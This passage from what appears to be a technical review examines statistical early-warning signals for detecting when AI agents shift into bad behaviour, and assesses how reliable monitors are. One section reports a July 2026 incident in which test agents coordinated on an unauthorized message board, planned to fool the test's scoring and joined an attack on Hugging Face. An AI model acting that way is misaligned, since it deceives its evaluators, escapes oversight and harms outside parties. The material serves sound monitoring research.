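The prompt's term is positive if the prompt favors good output. But if G·B is larger than G·G, the other term is negative, and each good output pushes the head a little closer to bad output. The balance reaches zero at

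N = [P·(G − B) / G·(B − G)] × e^(P·G − G·G)

N, rounded up, is the number of good outputs before the first bad one. Each part of a multi-part prompt adds its own term to the balance.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give an example with two-dimensional vectors: P = (0.4, −0.3), G = (0.8, 0) and B = (0.9, 0.5). Here G·G is 0.64 and G·B is 0.72, so good outputs do favor bad ones. The conversation consists of a question, two copies of a remark C, and the question again. The remark points either away from bad output, with C = (−0.2, −0.2), or toward it, with C = (0.2, 0.2). The formula gives these balances:

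| Good outputs so far | Balance if the remark points away from bad output | Balance if it points toward bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.20 | – |
| 3 | 0.05 | – |
| 4 | −0.10 | – |

With one remark, the output tips after four good outputs, and with the other, after one. The balance drops by 0.15 with each output, but a reader sees no change until the output tips. In this model, nothing pushes the balance back up, so there is no valley and no recovery that could slow down. Variance and autocorrelation would therefore be the wrong tools, but a monitor with access to the model's internal vectors could compute the tipping point directly. For an agent, it would have to recompute that point at every step, because each tool result adds a new vector.

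Delayed tipping depends on the lengths of the vectors. If G and B were equally long, G·B could never exceed G·G, and good output would continue forever. Real models also have many layers, some of which rescale vectors. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the theory to many layers and found that extra layers preserve more of the prompt's influence and delay the tipping. In one of their examples, the single-head formula gave 3.08, and three good outputs came before the first bad one. They say the mechanism does not cover every kind of failure.

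The formula predicts how many steps the output takes to tip, but the tests on real models check only whether it is bad at once or after some delay. *Competition for attention* used six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, and the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. Always answering "at once" would have been right in 13, three fewer than the formula. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 of 21. It compared this result with coin flips, which are too easy a standard when most cases fall into one class.

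All 21 cases come from the same three questions: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" The method predicts the rest of a model's answer only after the model has produced one token, which is a word or part of a word. The seven models, which include GPT-2, only continue text, and none used tools to pursue a goal.

*Fusion-fission forecasts* also analyzed 207,443 chatbot turns from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A higher share of bad content earlier in the conversation went with much higher odds of a bad next turn (an odds ratio of 4.7), while the length of the conversation made no detectable difference. This pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if some conversations were worse than others throughout. The bad turns clustered somewhat, but far less than we would expect of a lasting regime, and they did not form long unbroken stretches.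 Their lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.09, compared with −0.07 when Johnson and Huo shuffled the turns within each conversation.

### Breakdown, goals and personas in long runs

*Beyond pass@1* is one of the few studies that record when breakdowns occur within a run. It reports that on the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had "meltdowns" in 19% of runs, with a median onset at step 17. MiniMax M2.5 had them in 13% of runs, with a median onset at step 24, and the other eight models each had them in at most 4%.

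These numbers depend heavily on the detector. It computes the entropy of the last five tool calls, which measures how evenly they are spread over different tools, and raises an alarm when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than five steps earlier. Five calls exceed that threshold whenever they include at least four different tools, as when an agent lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and searches the web. An agent that keeps calling one tool has an entropy of zero, so it would not trigger an alarm. The harness also ended any run in which the agent made an identical call three times within six steps, so the study could hardly have observed a lasting loop. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also earned the most partial credit on the longest tasks. The paper takes this as a sign that capable models try more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them. It seems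 at least as likely that many of the alarms were triggered by ordinary, varied work.

For changes of goal or persona, ContextEcho's measurements are too far apart to tell a jump from a steady change. The loops in the vending-machine test remain the best examples of a lasting change within a single run, but we don't know how quickly the agents entered them, or whether the agents were recovering more slowly from small setbacks before that. Sudden and lasting changes probably occur in some runs, but nobody has yet measured one closely enough to say which type of shift it was.

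### Corrections that arrive too late

Groups of agents can also become unstable together. In many systems one agent checks the claims of the others, and its correction arrives a few rounds late, when they have already built on the mistake. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, worked out when such corrections make matters worse. In the simplest version of the model, the group has an error e, and each round removes a fraction β of the error from δ rounds earlier:

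e(t + 1) = e(t) − β × e(t − δ)

For delays of one round or more, the error dies out only if β is smaller than 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two rounds and 0.285 for five. Suppose the delay is two rounds and the error has been 1 for some time. With β = 0.5, the error swings to −0.75, then to 0.56, and fades. With β = 0.7, it swings to −1.31, then to 1.56, and keeps growing, because the group keeps correcting for an error after it has already overcorrected it. The full model also lets agents move toward their neighbors' views. If they do this without delay, the limit is somewhat higher for correction delays of two rounds or more.

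Near the limit, the swings take longer and longer to fade, which is a form of critical slowing down. But the usual indicators, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation, would not both rise. With a delay of two rounds and a small independent disturbance added to the equation in every round, the variance grows more than ninefold as β rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while lag-1 autocorrelation falls slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81. A monitor that requires both to rise would miss the approach to the limit.

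It is uncertain whether language models follow such an equation. In one of Itkin's experiments, agents estimated eight numerical quantities. An outside program computed a delayed correction, and the prompt told the agents to follow it. With β = 0.5, the estimates of five of the six models varied clearly more when the correction lagged by five rounds than when it had no lag. For Qwen3.6-35B, variability rose from 0.055 to 0.265. This shows that models can carry out an unstable rule when given one.

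The more realistic experiment used 400 factual questions and a second copy of the model as the checker, which received the answers either immediately or five rounds late. The agents declined to answer so often that the results are consistent with delay either increasing or decreasing variability. Even where the equation holds, it predicts growing swings rather than a jump to a new, stable pattern.

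### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events in enough detail to examine whether the agents' behavior shifted suddenly. On the evening of July 8, agents began exchanging messages on an unauthorized message board, and within a few hours more than 50 were taking part. By July 10, most messages were about ways to fool the test's scoring. The attack began on July 11, and by that afternoon it involved about 700 agents, the vast majority of those using the board at the time.

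The attack spread within a day, after a build-up of more than two days. However, OpenAI launched additional batches of agents on July 10 and 11, so part of the increase came from having more agents running, not from changes in how each agent behaved. Separating the two would require knowing, for each batch, what share of active agents joined in each hour. Agents that arrived late also found a board already full of plans for cheating, so their joining may have been closer to a response to an outside shock than to the slow weakening of a regime.

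Whether the onset counts as abrupt also depends on which event is chosen. The agents first attacked an outside company on July 11, but they had been using a forbidden channel and looking for ways to cheat since the first evening. Anyone who read the board on July 9 would have had about two days' notice of the attack without any statistical analysis.

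## Choosing what to record from an agent's run

Warning indicators such as variance and autocorrelation are computed from a series of numbers, but an agent's run is a log of text and tool calls. Someone has to choose which numbers to extract from the log, and a poor choice can make both indicators rise even when the agent is stable.

### From ten steps to two series

In steps 41 to 50 of the invented coding run, the agent still works normally. One series can track how varied its tool calls are, and another how often its commands fail. We can measure variety with the entropy of the last five calls, as the meltdown detector in *Beyond pass@1* does. The entropy in bits is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over all tools, where p is the share of calls that go to each tool. At step 45, four of the last five calls read files and one searches, so the entropy is −0.8·log₂(0.8) − 0.2·log₂(0.2) = 0.72 bits.

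| Step | Tool call | Failed? | Entropy, last five calls | Failure rate, last five calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Search | No | – | – |
| 42 | Read | No | – | – |
| 43 | Read | No | – | – |
| 44 | Read | No | – | – |
| 45 | Read | No | 0.72 | 0 |
| 46 | Edit | No | 0.72 | 0 |
| 47 | Test | Yes | 1.37 | 0.2 |
| 48 | Read | No | 1.37 | 0.2 |
| 49 | Search | No | 1.92 | 0.2 |
| 50 | Edit | No | 1.92 | 0.2 |

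Both series rise, although the agent has only finished its first reading and begun to edit. The entropy at step 50, 1.92 bits, would trigger the meltdown detector. *Beyond pass@1* requires a recent rise as well as a high value to avoid flagging agents that explore steadily, but an ordinary change from reading to editing also produces such a rise.

Neighboring values in these series also share four of their five calls, so the failure rate has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8 even if the failures are independent. A better approach is to store the raw entries (which tool was called and whether it failed) and average them later over stretches that don't overlap.

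### Six kinds of signal

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Ordinary event that moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of tool calls | Log of tool calls | Almost none | The agent finishes reading and starts editing |
| Errors and retries | Log with tool results | Almost none | It writes a test that must fail until the bug is fixed |
| Distance between texts | The agent's text | Milliseconds per text | It opens a file on another subject |
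| Agreement with the true state | Log and an independent record of the truth | Often an extra model call per step | A colleague changes a file without telling the agent |
| Token probabilities | An interface that returns them, or a second model | Nothing extra, or a fraction of a second per step | It copies unfamiliar names into a command |
| Hidden states | The model's weights | Running the model oneself | It turns from looking up data to answering the user |

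**Tool calls.** Neither high nor low entropy is necessarily bad. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) points out that low entropy may reflect sensible specialization, and high entropy may reflect either broad exploration or an inability to pick the right tool. Entropy also ignores order, so an agent that reads, edits and tests in turn has the same entropy as one that makes the same calls in random order. To capture order, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) labels each action by its purpose and counts sequences of four labels.

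If the model's probabilities are available, entropy can be computed without a window of past calls. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) computes it at each step from the probabilities of 17 possible actions (16 tool calls and a reply). Low entropy does not show that the action is right, because an agent can be certain of a wrong one.

**Errors and retries.** *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 64,380 coding runs from 126 combinations of model and harness. It identified errors by searching tool results for patterns such as failed tests and timeouts. Successful runs tended to have lower error rates than failed runs in 47 combinations and higher error rates in 48. An agent that tests after every edit produces errors as a normal part of its work. It also produces "retries" if any command that repeats an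 earlier one word for word counts as a repetition, as it did in this study. These are averages over whole runs, so a rise within a run might still precede a shift. But an operator can't set a threshold on one harness and assume that it works on another.

**Distance between texts.** A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the distance between two embeddings is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The small embedding model in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) takes 8 milliseconds per text on a graphics processor. Choosing which texts to compare is harder. The distance from the first step grows as the work progresses, while the distance between consecutive steps can stay level in a healthy run. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) instead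 compares the whole text so far with and without its latest token. As the text grows, each new token makes up a smaller share of it, so this distance will tend to shrink even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

A third option is to compare recent texts with a baseline. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a monitor that compares the average embedding of 500 approved reasoning texts with the average of the latest 100. When they set the alarm threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline, healthy agents exceeded it about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because averages of fewer texts are noisier. The distance that arises by chance is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 between the two halves, but to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 between the full baseline and the latest 100 texts, which is 50% more. The baseline also becomes invalid whenever the provider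 updates the agent's model or the operator changes the embedding model.

**Agreement with the true state.** An agent can be wrong about its surroundings without any of these signals changing. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, again compare the agent's picture of the world with the true state, but they infer that picture from the log of the run. The picture includes how far the task has progressed and what the next subgoal is. If component k of the picture is wrong by dₖ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has weight wₖ, the error is √(Σ wₖdₖ²), and fidelity is 1 minus the error. With four equally weighted components, fidelity falls from 1 to 0.5 when one is completely wrong, and to 0.29 when two are.

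Measuring fidelity can reveal problems that a failure rate misses. At intermediate conclusions in GAIA, a test for general assistants, the share of valid actions exceeded average fidelity by 0.857, so at least 85.7% of those actions were valid while fidelity averaged at most 0.143. For a coding agent outside a simulator, version control can supply part of the true state by listing which files have changed.

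**Token probabilities** show how likely the model was to write each token it wrote, but providers of closed models often withhold them. According to Anthropic's compatibility guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the field for them is always empty when developers use Claude through the OpenAI SDK. Microsoft listed them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models in 2025. Developers report similar limits for the GPT-5 series in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* and for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*.

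*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) gets around this with a small open model that reads the agent's finished text and computes the probability that it would have written each token itself. This takes about 0.1 seconds per step on one A100 graphics processor. The small model first needs training on similar runs, which took about 50 processor-hours. On one coding benchmark, its scores predicted next-command failure with an AUC of 0.61 before this training and 0.77 after.

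The meaning of token entropy also varies with the harness. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared runs of one model, Gemma 4 31B, that made different numbers of tool calls. In the harness OpenClaw, entropy was highest in runs with one call, whether the answer was right or wrong. In OpenCode, entropy in runs with wrong answers rose with the number of calls, up to about four.

**Hidden states.** A model's hidden states are the lists of numbers its layers pass to each other. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) record one per conversation turn from a fixed layer, just before the agent acts. Their measures separated successful from failed runs poorly while the agent looked things up, and best when it sent the user several replies in a row.

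### Tokens, steps or turns

A series can have one value per token, per step or per conversation turn. Steps are usually the best choice for an agent with tools, because it can discover and correct a mistake only when a tool returns a result. Turns vary more in length, since one user message may set off three tool calls or thirty. Harnesses also define turns differently. Ma and colleagues found that some count every call to the model as a turn, while others count a whole stage, such as locating the bug.

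Token-level data is suited to detecting changes within a step, but averaging it over the step can hide those changes. Token entropy is high while the agent reasons and drops sharply when it writes the command. Grotov and Malykh found that before a command failed, the agent was more uncertain than usual while reasoning but less uncertain than usual while writing the command. These differences partly cancel in a single average. Measuring reasoning and commands separately raised the AUC on the same benchmark from 0.71 to 0.76. A single average also rises if the agent just reasons longer before each command.

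Sampling by tokens when an agent's behavior changes by steps can create a false trend. Suppose half of any deviation fades with each step, so the lag-1 autocorrelation between steps is always 0.5, but the monitor records a value every 1,000 tokens. While steps are 250 tokens long, it records every fourth step, and the measured autocorrelation is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Once steps grow to 1,000 tokens, it records every step, and the measured autocorrelation is 0.5. This rise looks like critical slowing down, but the agent still takes the same number of steps to recover.

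Counts have a similar problem. If one command in ten fails and turns grow from 5 commands to 20, the mean number of failures per turn rises from 0.5 to 2 and the variance from 0.45 to 1.8. Dividing the count by the number of commands corrects the mean. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) makes a comparable correction by scaling the change in entropy after a tool call to the stretch of text that follows.

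Liang and colleagues observed that failed runs were longer than successful ones, and that a longer path accumulates more variance whatever its outcome. Recording one hidden state per turn removes the effect of wordy turns, but a 40-turn run still has twice as many points as a 20-turn run. Comparing both at turn 20 is safer.

### Changes of task phase

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) divides bug repair into three phases: finding the bug, changing the code and checking the change. Moving from one phase to the next is normal, but it can produce the same pattern that a monitor is designed to detect as a sudden shift in behavior.

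Suppose the distance between successive texts averages 0.2 while the agent reads and 0.5 while it edits. In both phases the standard deviation is 0.05 and the steps are uncorrelated, so the variance is 0.0025 and the autocorrelation is 0. In a window of 50 steps, half reading and half editing, each phase's mean lies 0.15 from the overall mean. This adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the variance, making it ten times as large. The autocorrelation rises to about 0.85 because neighboring steps nearly always lie on the same side of the overall mean. Both indicators rise over the first 25 editing steps and fall only as the remaining reading steps leave the window. Subtracting a smooth trend first removes only part of such an abrupt jump.

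An operator can label each step with its phase, compute the indicators separately for each phase, and compare, for example, the third stretch of editing with the first. Single stretches are often too short for this, in which case it helps to compare them with the same phase in null runs. If the agent reads, edits and tests in a cycle of only a few steps, it is better to compute one value per cycle.

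The labels have to come from more than the tool's name because, as *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* points out, an agent may use the same editing tool to write a test that reproduces the bug, to fix the application, or to write a test that checks the fix. The labels must also rely only on steps already taken, or a monitor that works in a study will fail in use. Each harness needs its own comparison runs. In one group of configurations that Ma and colleagues identified, 96% of exploration fell in the first quarter of the run, while in another only 18% did.

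### Rates, counts and categories

Few of an agent's signals behave like the quantity the theory describes, which can move freely in both directions and receives random pushes of constant strength.

If we record 1 when a command fails and 0 when it succeeds, and commands fail with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). If harder tasks raise the failure rate from 5% to 20%, the variance more than triples, from 0.0475 to 0.16, even if the agent recovers from each failure as quickly as before. Above 50%, a higher failure rate lowers the variance, so a rise from 80% to 95% reduces it from 0.16 to 0.0475. For such a signal, the variance adds no information beyond the mean unless it exceeds the value that the formula predicts.

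The same applies to a failure rate over n steps, whose variance is p(1 − p)/n if the failures are independent and each step fails with probability p. Statisticians often replace this rate with the arcsine of its square root, which has a variance of about 1/(4n) for any p, as long as the n steps contain more than a few failures and successes. Autocorrelation is more robust, since it is zero for independent failures at any constant rate. But if the rate changes within the window, the autocorrelation rises just as it does at a change of phase.

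Counts of rare events have a variance roughly equal to their mean, so the two rise together. The entropy of five tool calls can take only seven values, so it changes in jumps.

Categories such as "read", "edit" and "test" have no natural order. If an operator numbers them 1, 2 and 3, the series for an agent that alternates between reading and testing has a variance of 1. Swapping the numbers for editing and testing lowers the variance to 0.25, even though the behavior is the same. It makes more sense to turn each category into its own yes-or-no series, and then to allow for the fact that the variance of each series, p(1 − p), changes with p, the fraction of steps in that category.

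## Computing the indicators

An operator who has a series with one value per step can compute its variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in a few lines of code. It is much harder to tell whether a rise in either is due to chance, and a run of 200 steps often contains too little data to do so.

### The standard procedure

The usual procedure comes from ecology. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) demonstrates it on a simulated population under grazing. The grazing rate rises over 1,000 steps, the population collapses at about step 970, and the paper analyzes only the steps before then.

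The first step is to remove slow trends, because a series that climbs steadily has high variance and autocorrelation even if the system recovers from disturbances as quickly as ever. Dakos and colleagues smoothed the series with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, and subtracted the smooth curve. The result depends on the filter's bandwidth, which is how widely it averages. A narrow filter follows the fluctuations and removes the signal along with the trend, while a wide one leaves part of the trend in place. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) tried many bandwidths and window lengths on a Greenland ice-core record of 132 points, slightly fewer than the 150 steps before the shift in the invented coding run. Whether autocorrelation rose or fell over the record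 depended on both settings.

A filter run over the whole record also uses later values, which a live monitor doesn't have. The monitor can instead fit a straight line to each window and subtract it. Taking the difference between neighboring values also removes a trend but can destroy the signal. If autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.95 while the random pushes stay the same, the variance of the series grows almost eightfold, but the variance of the differences falls by about a quarter.

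The next choice is the length of the rolling window. Dakos and colleagues used half the series, or 485 steps, and moved the window forward one step at a time. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, recommend at least 30 to 50 observations per window. A longer window gives steadier estimates but mixes old conditions with new ones. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) argues that the theory's interpretation of the statistics holds only if conditions change very little across the window, and that this is harder to ensure near a bifurcation because recovery takes longer there. In the invented run, a 100-step window ending at step 150 still includes 40 steps from before the faulty summary.

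Within each window, the variance is the sum of the squared deviations from the window's mean, divided by the number of values minus one. The lag-1 autocorrelation is the sum of the products of neighboring deviations, divided by the sum of the squared deviations. For the values 1, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −1, the mean is 0, the squares add up to 12 and the products add up to 7. The variance is therefore 12/5 = 2.4 and the autocorrelation is 7/12 ≈ 0.58.

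Short windows underestimate autocorrelation. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) gives the bias as about −2a/n, where a is the true autocorrelation and n the number of steps. In a 50-step window, a true value of 0.95 is estimated as about 0.91 on average. The window length should therefore stay fixed, because if it grows from 20 steps to 100, a constant autocorrelation of 0.7 appears to rise from 0.63 to 0.69.

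Kendall's tau then summarizes the trend in each indicator. It is the number of pairs of indicator values that rise over time minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. The values 0.41, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.60 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Only the order of the values matters, so 0.410, 0.413, 0.412 and 0.414 have the same tau. In the grazing simulation, tau for autocorrelation was 0.94. Dakos and colleagues repeated the calculation with windows from 25% to 75% of the series and with a range of bandwidths. Autocorrelation rose every time, but the standard deviation fell for some narrow bandwidths.

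### Why overlapping windows exaggerate a trend

The usual significance test for tau assumes that the indicator values are independent. With n independent values and no trend, tau varies around zero with a variance of

2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))

Moving a 50-step window one step at a time through the 150 steps before the invented shift gives 101 indicator values. With 101 values, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.07 for tau, and any tau above 0.13 counts as significant under the test.

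Neighboring windows share 49 of their 50 steps, so one unusual stretch of the run affects dozens of indicator values in a row. The 150 steps contain only three windows that don't overlap. Three independent values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, which gives a Kendall's tau of 1.

Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, measured the effect on simulated series with no change in conditions. A tau at the 90th percentile for windows of 5% of the series was only at the 60th percentile for windows of 50%. They recommend a modified test that multiplies the variance of tau by

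1 + [2/(n(n − 1)(n − 2))] × Σ (n − i)(n − i − 1)(n − i − 2) × ρ(i)

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n − 1 and ρ(i) is the correlation between the ranks of indicator values i steps apart. If ρ(i) equals the share of steps that two windows have in common, the standard deviation in the example rises from 0.07 to 0.37, and tau has to exceed about 0.73 to be significant. Chen and colleagues checked the modified test with windows of 100 observations in series of 12,000, so it may be less accurate with only three separate windows.

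### Comparing a trend with simulated series

The more common remedy is to simulate series with no approaching shift, called surrogates. Dakos and colleagues fitted a model to the detrended data in which each value depends on earlier values and earlier noise through fixed coefficients. They generated 1,000 surrogates of the same length from this model and computed tau for each. The p-value is the share of surrogates with a tau at least as high as the real one. The surrogates go through the same overlapping windows as the real series, so the exaggeration affects both equally.

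In a simulation with 970 steps and a known tipping point, the p-value for autocorrelation was at most 0.001. For the standard deviation it was 0.073 with the main choice of window and filter, above the usual 5% significance level.

A small p-value means that the fitted model would rarely produce the observed trend, not that a shift is likely. As Chen and colleagues point out, a p-value of 0.1% does not mean that the probability of a transition is 99.9%. An agent can also produce a small p-value just by moving from reading to editing, so recorded runs of the same agent without a shift are a better comparison than simulated series, if the operator has enough of them.

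Tau also does a poor job of separating series that are approaching a transition from those that are not. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), the distributions of tau for variance and autocorrelation overlapped extensively in three datasets. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) instead uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that autocorrelation has increased, but the method's sensitivity to real increases was still only moderate.

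### How many steps a comparison needs

The simplest model of a series with memory shows how much data an operator needs. Let

x(t) = a·x(t − 1) + noise

where the noise is independent at each step and has a variance of 1. The number a is the share of a deviation that remains after one step, and it equals the lag-1 autocorrelation. The variance of x is 1/(1 − a²), which is 1.33 for a = 0.5, 1.96 for a = 0.7 and 10.3 for a = 0.95.

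Suppose that the lag-1 autocorrelation, a, rises from 0.5 early in a run to 0.7 later, and that an operator estimates it in two separate windows of n steps each. The standard error of each estimate is approximately √((1 − a²)/n). With 50 steps per window, this is 0.122 for the early window and 0.101 for the late one, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.122² + 0.101²) = 0.159. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 0.2/0.159, or about 1.3, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Solving 0.2/√((0.75 + 0.51)/n) = 1.96 shows that a difference of 0.2 would reach that threshold with about 121 steps in each window.

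Even 121 steps per window would reveal the rise only half the time, because the estimated difference falls below its true value as often as above it.

| Steps in each window | Steps in both windows | z for a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 75 | 150 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 121 | 242 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 247 | 494 | 2.8 | 80% |

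A 200-step run is therefore too short to show a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 reliably, even if the operator uses every step. In the invented run, the shift begins at step 151, which leaves two windows of 75 steps before it. Pooling runs helps researchers more than operators. Five similar runs with 50-step windows provide 250 steps for each estimate, which is enough to find out whether agents of this kind tend to slow down, but the result doesn't show which of the five is about to shift.

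Larger changes are easier to detect. With 50-step windows, a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 would be detected about four times in five. But noise usually triggers a fold before autocorrelation gets close to 1, so many runs would shift before reaching 0.9. The standard error is also less reliable at high autocorrelation, because a 50-step window then contains few independent stretches of behavior. If a = 0.95, a deviation takes about 20 steps to shrink to a third of its size, so the window covers only two or three such periods. The windows in a simulation test in *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) covered about 1,000.

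Variance detects the change even less reliably in this example, with a z of about 0.8 for 50-step windows. It can be the better indicator when disturbances arrive continuously and build up between measurements, because the same slowing then nearly doubles the variance instead of raising it by half. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, calculated for a large system of ocean currents that a 50-year window could reveal a rise in variance at a point where detecting a rise in autocorrelation would take about 75 years. They also use a stricter rule, requiring the difference to exceed 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors, which means that telling an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes about 240 steps per window.

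Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 400 simulations of a harvested population driven toward its tipping point. They computed tau for the variance in each simulation. With 2,000 observations per series, tau was mostly positive, as expected near a tipping point. With 200 or fewer, its distribution was almost symmetric around zero, barely different from that of random data. They obtained the shorter series by keeping at most one in every hundred observations, which also weakens the link between neighboring values, so the result doesn't apply exactly to an agent recorded at all 200 steps.

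### Skewness, flickering and connected units

Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, can also grow near a fold. Scheffer and colleagues explain that the slope is gentler on the side of the ridge, so the system lingers there. Skewness needs large samples and is very sensitive to outliers. In the simulation by Dakos and colleagues, its trend was not significant even with 970 steps. For a series that records only failures and successes, skewness depends entirely on the failure rate, so it adds no further information.

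Flickering occurs when strong noise pushes the system back and forth between two regimes before it settles in the new one. In a second simulation by Dakos and colleagues, visits to the collapsed state became more frequent after step 2,000 of 10,000. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell, because by then the system spent most of its time in the collapsed state. An operator who waited for a steady rise would have missed the most advanced stage. A coding agent that flickers might delete a few files, return to normal work and later do it again. The first episode would already do damage, so flickering is useful as a warning only if brief visits to the bad regime are harmless.

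Lag-1 autocorrelation can also stay low as a system loses stability. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* shows that if deviations oscillate as they fade, the autocorrelation approaches the cosine of the angle the oscillation covers in one step. If the oscillation repeats every six steps, this angle is 60 degrees and the limit is 0.5, while the variance still grows without bound. An agent that alternately overcorrects and undercorrects a problem might behave this way.

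In a system of many connected units, such as a group of agents that exchange messages, an operator can measure the variance across units at a single moment instead of waiting for a long time series. This variance can be hard to interpret because units differ even when the system is working normally. A testing agent, for example, normally sees more errors than one that writes documentation. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) simulated such systems and found that the plain variance across units often fell as the tipping point approached. When weaker connections brought the system closer to tipping, they also made the units more alike.

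Subtracting each unit's own average, taken from a period far from the tipping point, made the variance much more reliable. The tests covered ten combinations of a model and a changing condition, each on 40 networks. In eight of the ten, the corrected variance rose more and more steeply before the tipping point in at least 85% of the networks. The correction also worked well with up to 80% of the units left out. Applying it to a group of agents would require a record of each agent's normal behavior in its role.

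### Forecasting from variance alone

A rising indicator doesn't tell an operator how far away the shift is. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, tries to estimate this from the shape of the rise. Near a bifurcation, variance should grow faster and faster as the control parameter u approaches its critical value u_c. Masuda's method, TIPMOC, fits this curve to the variances observed so far:

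V = A/(u_c − u)^γ + B

TIPMOC also fits a straight line. When the curve fits much better than the line for three values of u in a row, TIPMOC raises an alarm and reports the fitted u_c as the forecast. For a fold, γ should be 1/2.

In simulations of systems that approached a bifurcation, TIPMOC raised an alarm in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the system. It raised no alarms for two systems without a bifurcation, each simulated 100 times. In one of these two, variance rose steadily only because the noise grew stronger. Tau averaged 0.87 in that system, higher than in any system that did approach a bifurcation, so an alarm based on a high tau would have given false alarms.

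The forecasts were less accurate. Masuda counted an estimate of the tipping point, u_c, as close if its error was at most a tenth of the distance from the starting value of u to the true tipping point. Between 21% and 91% of the estimates met this standard, depending on the system. When an alarm came early, the estimate tended to place the tipping point too early.

TIPMOC also needs more data than most agents produce. In the simulations, each variance came from 100 samples, and an alarm requires at least ten variances, or 1,000 steps. Overlapping windows would reduce this number but also make the method less sensitive. The operator would also have to know the control parameter, such as the amount of text in the context, or assume that it changes evenly. Masuda has not applied TIPMOC to real data, and notes that there is little experimental evidence that variance grows near real tipping points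 in the way the method assumes.

### Copying an agent and disturbing it

An operator can take two measurements of an agent that are seldom possible in an ecosystem. The first is to save the agent's complete state at one step, including its context and files, then restart many copies from there and measure how far they diverge. The second is to insert a harmless disturbance and count the steps until the agent recovers.

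In the simple model, copies that start from the same value have a variance of (1 − a^(2k))/(1 − a²) after k steps. After ten steps, this is 1.33 for a = 0.5, 1.96 for a = 0.7 and 6.6 for a = 0.95. To tell 0.5 from 0.7, the operator needs about 100 copies at each of two saved points, or roughly 2,000 agent steps. This uses far more computation than two windows of 121 steps, but the copies can run at the same time, so each measurement takes only as long as ten steps. A wide spread is also ambiguous, because copies may choose different good ways to fix the same bug.

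Copies may be more useful for estimating the risk directly. If 3 of 100 copies start deleting files within the next 50 steps, the risk over those steps is about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 9%. This estimate doesn't depend on slowing down, so it also works for shifts caused by chance. The copies need their own files and tools so that they can't do real damage. They also can't reproduce what a user or an outside service will do next.

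Disturbing the system is the most direct way to measure recovery. Scheffer and colleagues consider this impractical for most natural systems, but it has worked in a laboratory. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe an experiment by Veraart and colleagues in which a population in a small aquatic system recovered more slowly from minor disturbances as it approached a transition. For a coding agent, the harness could return one false timeout when the agent tries to read a file, then count the steps until the agent resumes its work.

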